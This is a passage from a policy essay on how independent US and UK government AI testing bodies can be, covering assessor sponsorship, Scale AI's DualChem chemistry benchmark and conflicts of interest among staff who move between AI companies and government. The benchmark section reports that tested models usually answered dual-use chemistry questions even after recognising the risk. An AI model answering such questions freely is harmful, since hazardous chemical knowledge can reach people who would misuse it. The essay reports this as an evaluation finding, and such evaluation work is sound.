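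However, these centres can be independent of developers and still depend on the government. The Pentagon, which was in court with Anthropic this year, sponsors several of them. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre that the federation names, so that centre would be checking its main customer's judgment. A centre with a different sponsor would be better, perhaps one of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

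The federation admits that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the bigger problem when the government gets a model for at most 30 days. To save time, the assessors could examine the classified benchmark before any model arrives, then recheck only a sample of the results. Congress could ask the GAO to review their work, since it has already shown that it can organise tests of AI models and doesn't report to the president.

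Contractors can also build the tests themselves. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. It was the first product of a February 2025 research agreement between Scale and the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

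Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. A typical model answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this.

Officials can learn something about safeguards from these results, but less about marginal risk. Only an uplift study could show whether a novice could use a correct answer in a laboratory, and whether the novice could have found it in a textbook.

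Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, which makes the arrangement attractive to a centre with $10 million. Scale has other reasons to take part, since it sells testing to governments and companies. Its head of policy told FedScoop that it could "easily" build more such benchmarks in any area the government cares about. Scale therefore benefits if officials think there are many dangers to measure. It may also have a reason to favour Meta, which trains its own AI models and bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

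Because Scale keeps the questions private, outside scientists can't check them for errors. CAISI could reduce its dependence on Scale by paying an independent chemist to check a random sample and by writing 100 extra questions that Scale never sees. If one company's models do much better on Scale's questions than on the government's, someone should find out why. NIST has begun to collect private test data of its own. In July it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

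OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Developers have a legitimate reason to want this, since a well-informed tester is less likely to shut down a model over a minor fault. But they may also prefer a friendly federal tester to a state attorney general, so Congress should decide the budget on grounds other than developers' support.

### People who move between laboratories and government

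The people who know most about testing frontier models often learned it at the companies that build them. AISI has recruited many of them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Recruits like these know which internal tests a company is likely to have run, and so which results to ask for. That knowledge goes out of date, so an institute needs to keep hiring as well as retain its staff.

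Some recruits have turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars to work at AISI, but most will probably not keep turning down such offers for a whole career. A tester who expects to apply to OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing it this year, although finding a major flaw might also help them get hired. Testers who used to work at an AI company may trust their old colleagues too easily or hold a grudge against them.

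Having to sell shares is a more concrete problem. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. A stake worth $100,000 at the beginning of 2023 could therefore have grown to more than $20 million, or somewhat less after allowing for newly issued shares. Few people will give that up for a government job. The United States can let officials who must sell shares postpone the capital gains tax, which softens the loss slightly but doesn't make up for the growth they miss.

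The Burns appointment shows how badly governments can handle these conflicts. Commerce told the Daily Signal that it had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But according to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

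If the Post is right, officials had a legitimate worry. US ethics rules generally bar new officials from specific matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless their agency makes an exception. A director who couldn't work on Anthropic's models would have been a serious handicap in the year of Mythos. But officials should have asked about this before appointing him, and they could have considered giving the Anthropic cases to a deputy. Rejecting anyone who has worked for an out-of-favour company would exclude many of the few people who can do the job. Researchers would also learn that joining the government is risky if their employer later quarrels with it.

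Governments also need rules for staff who leave. Former US officials may not represent a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, but they can usually take a job there. A long ban on joining any developer would make testers less tempted to be lenient with possible employers, but it would also put off good recruits unless the government paid them during the ban. It would be better to start by taking testers off a company's models as soon as they begin discussing a job with it.

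A small institute will struggle to apply even these modest rules. Suppose only two people at CAISSI can test a model for chemical risks, and one of them left the model's developer six months ago. The other has to do the work alone, with no qualified colleague to check it. A team of ten could lose three people to conflicts of interest and still have two groups working separately. Until CAISSI has a team that large, it could ask AISI to lend it a second tester, provided that person hasn't just left the same company.
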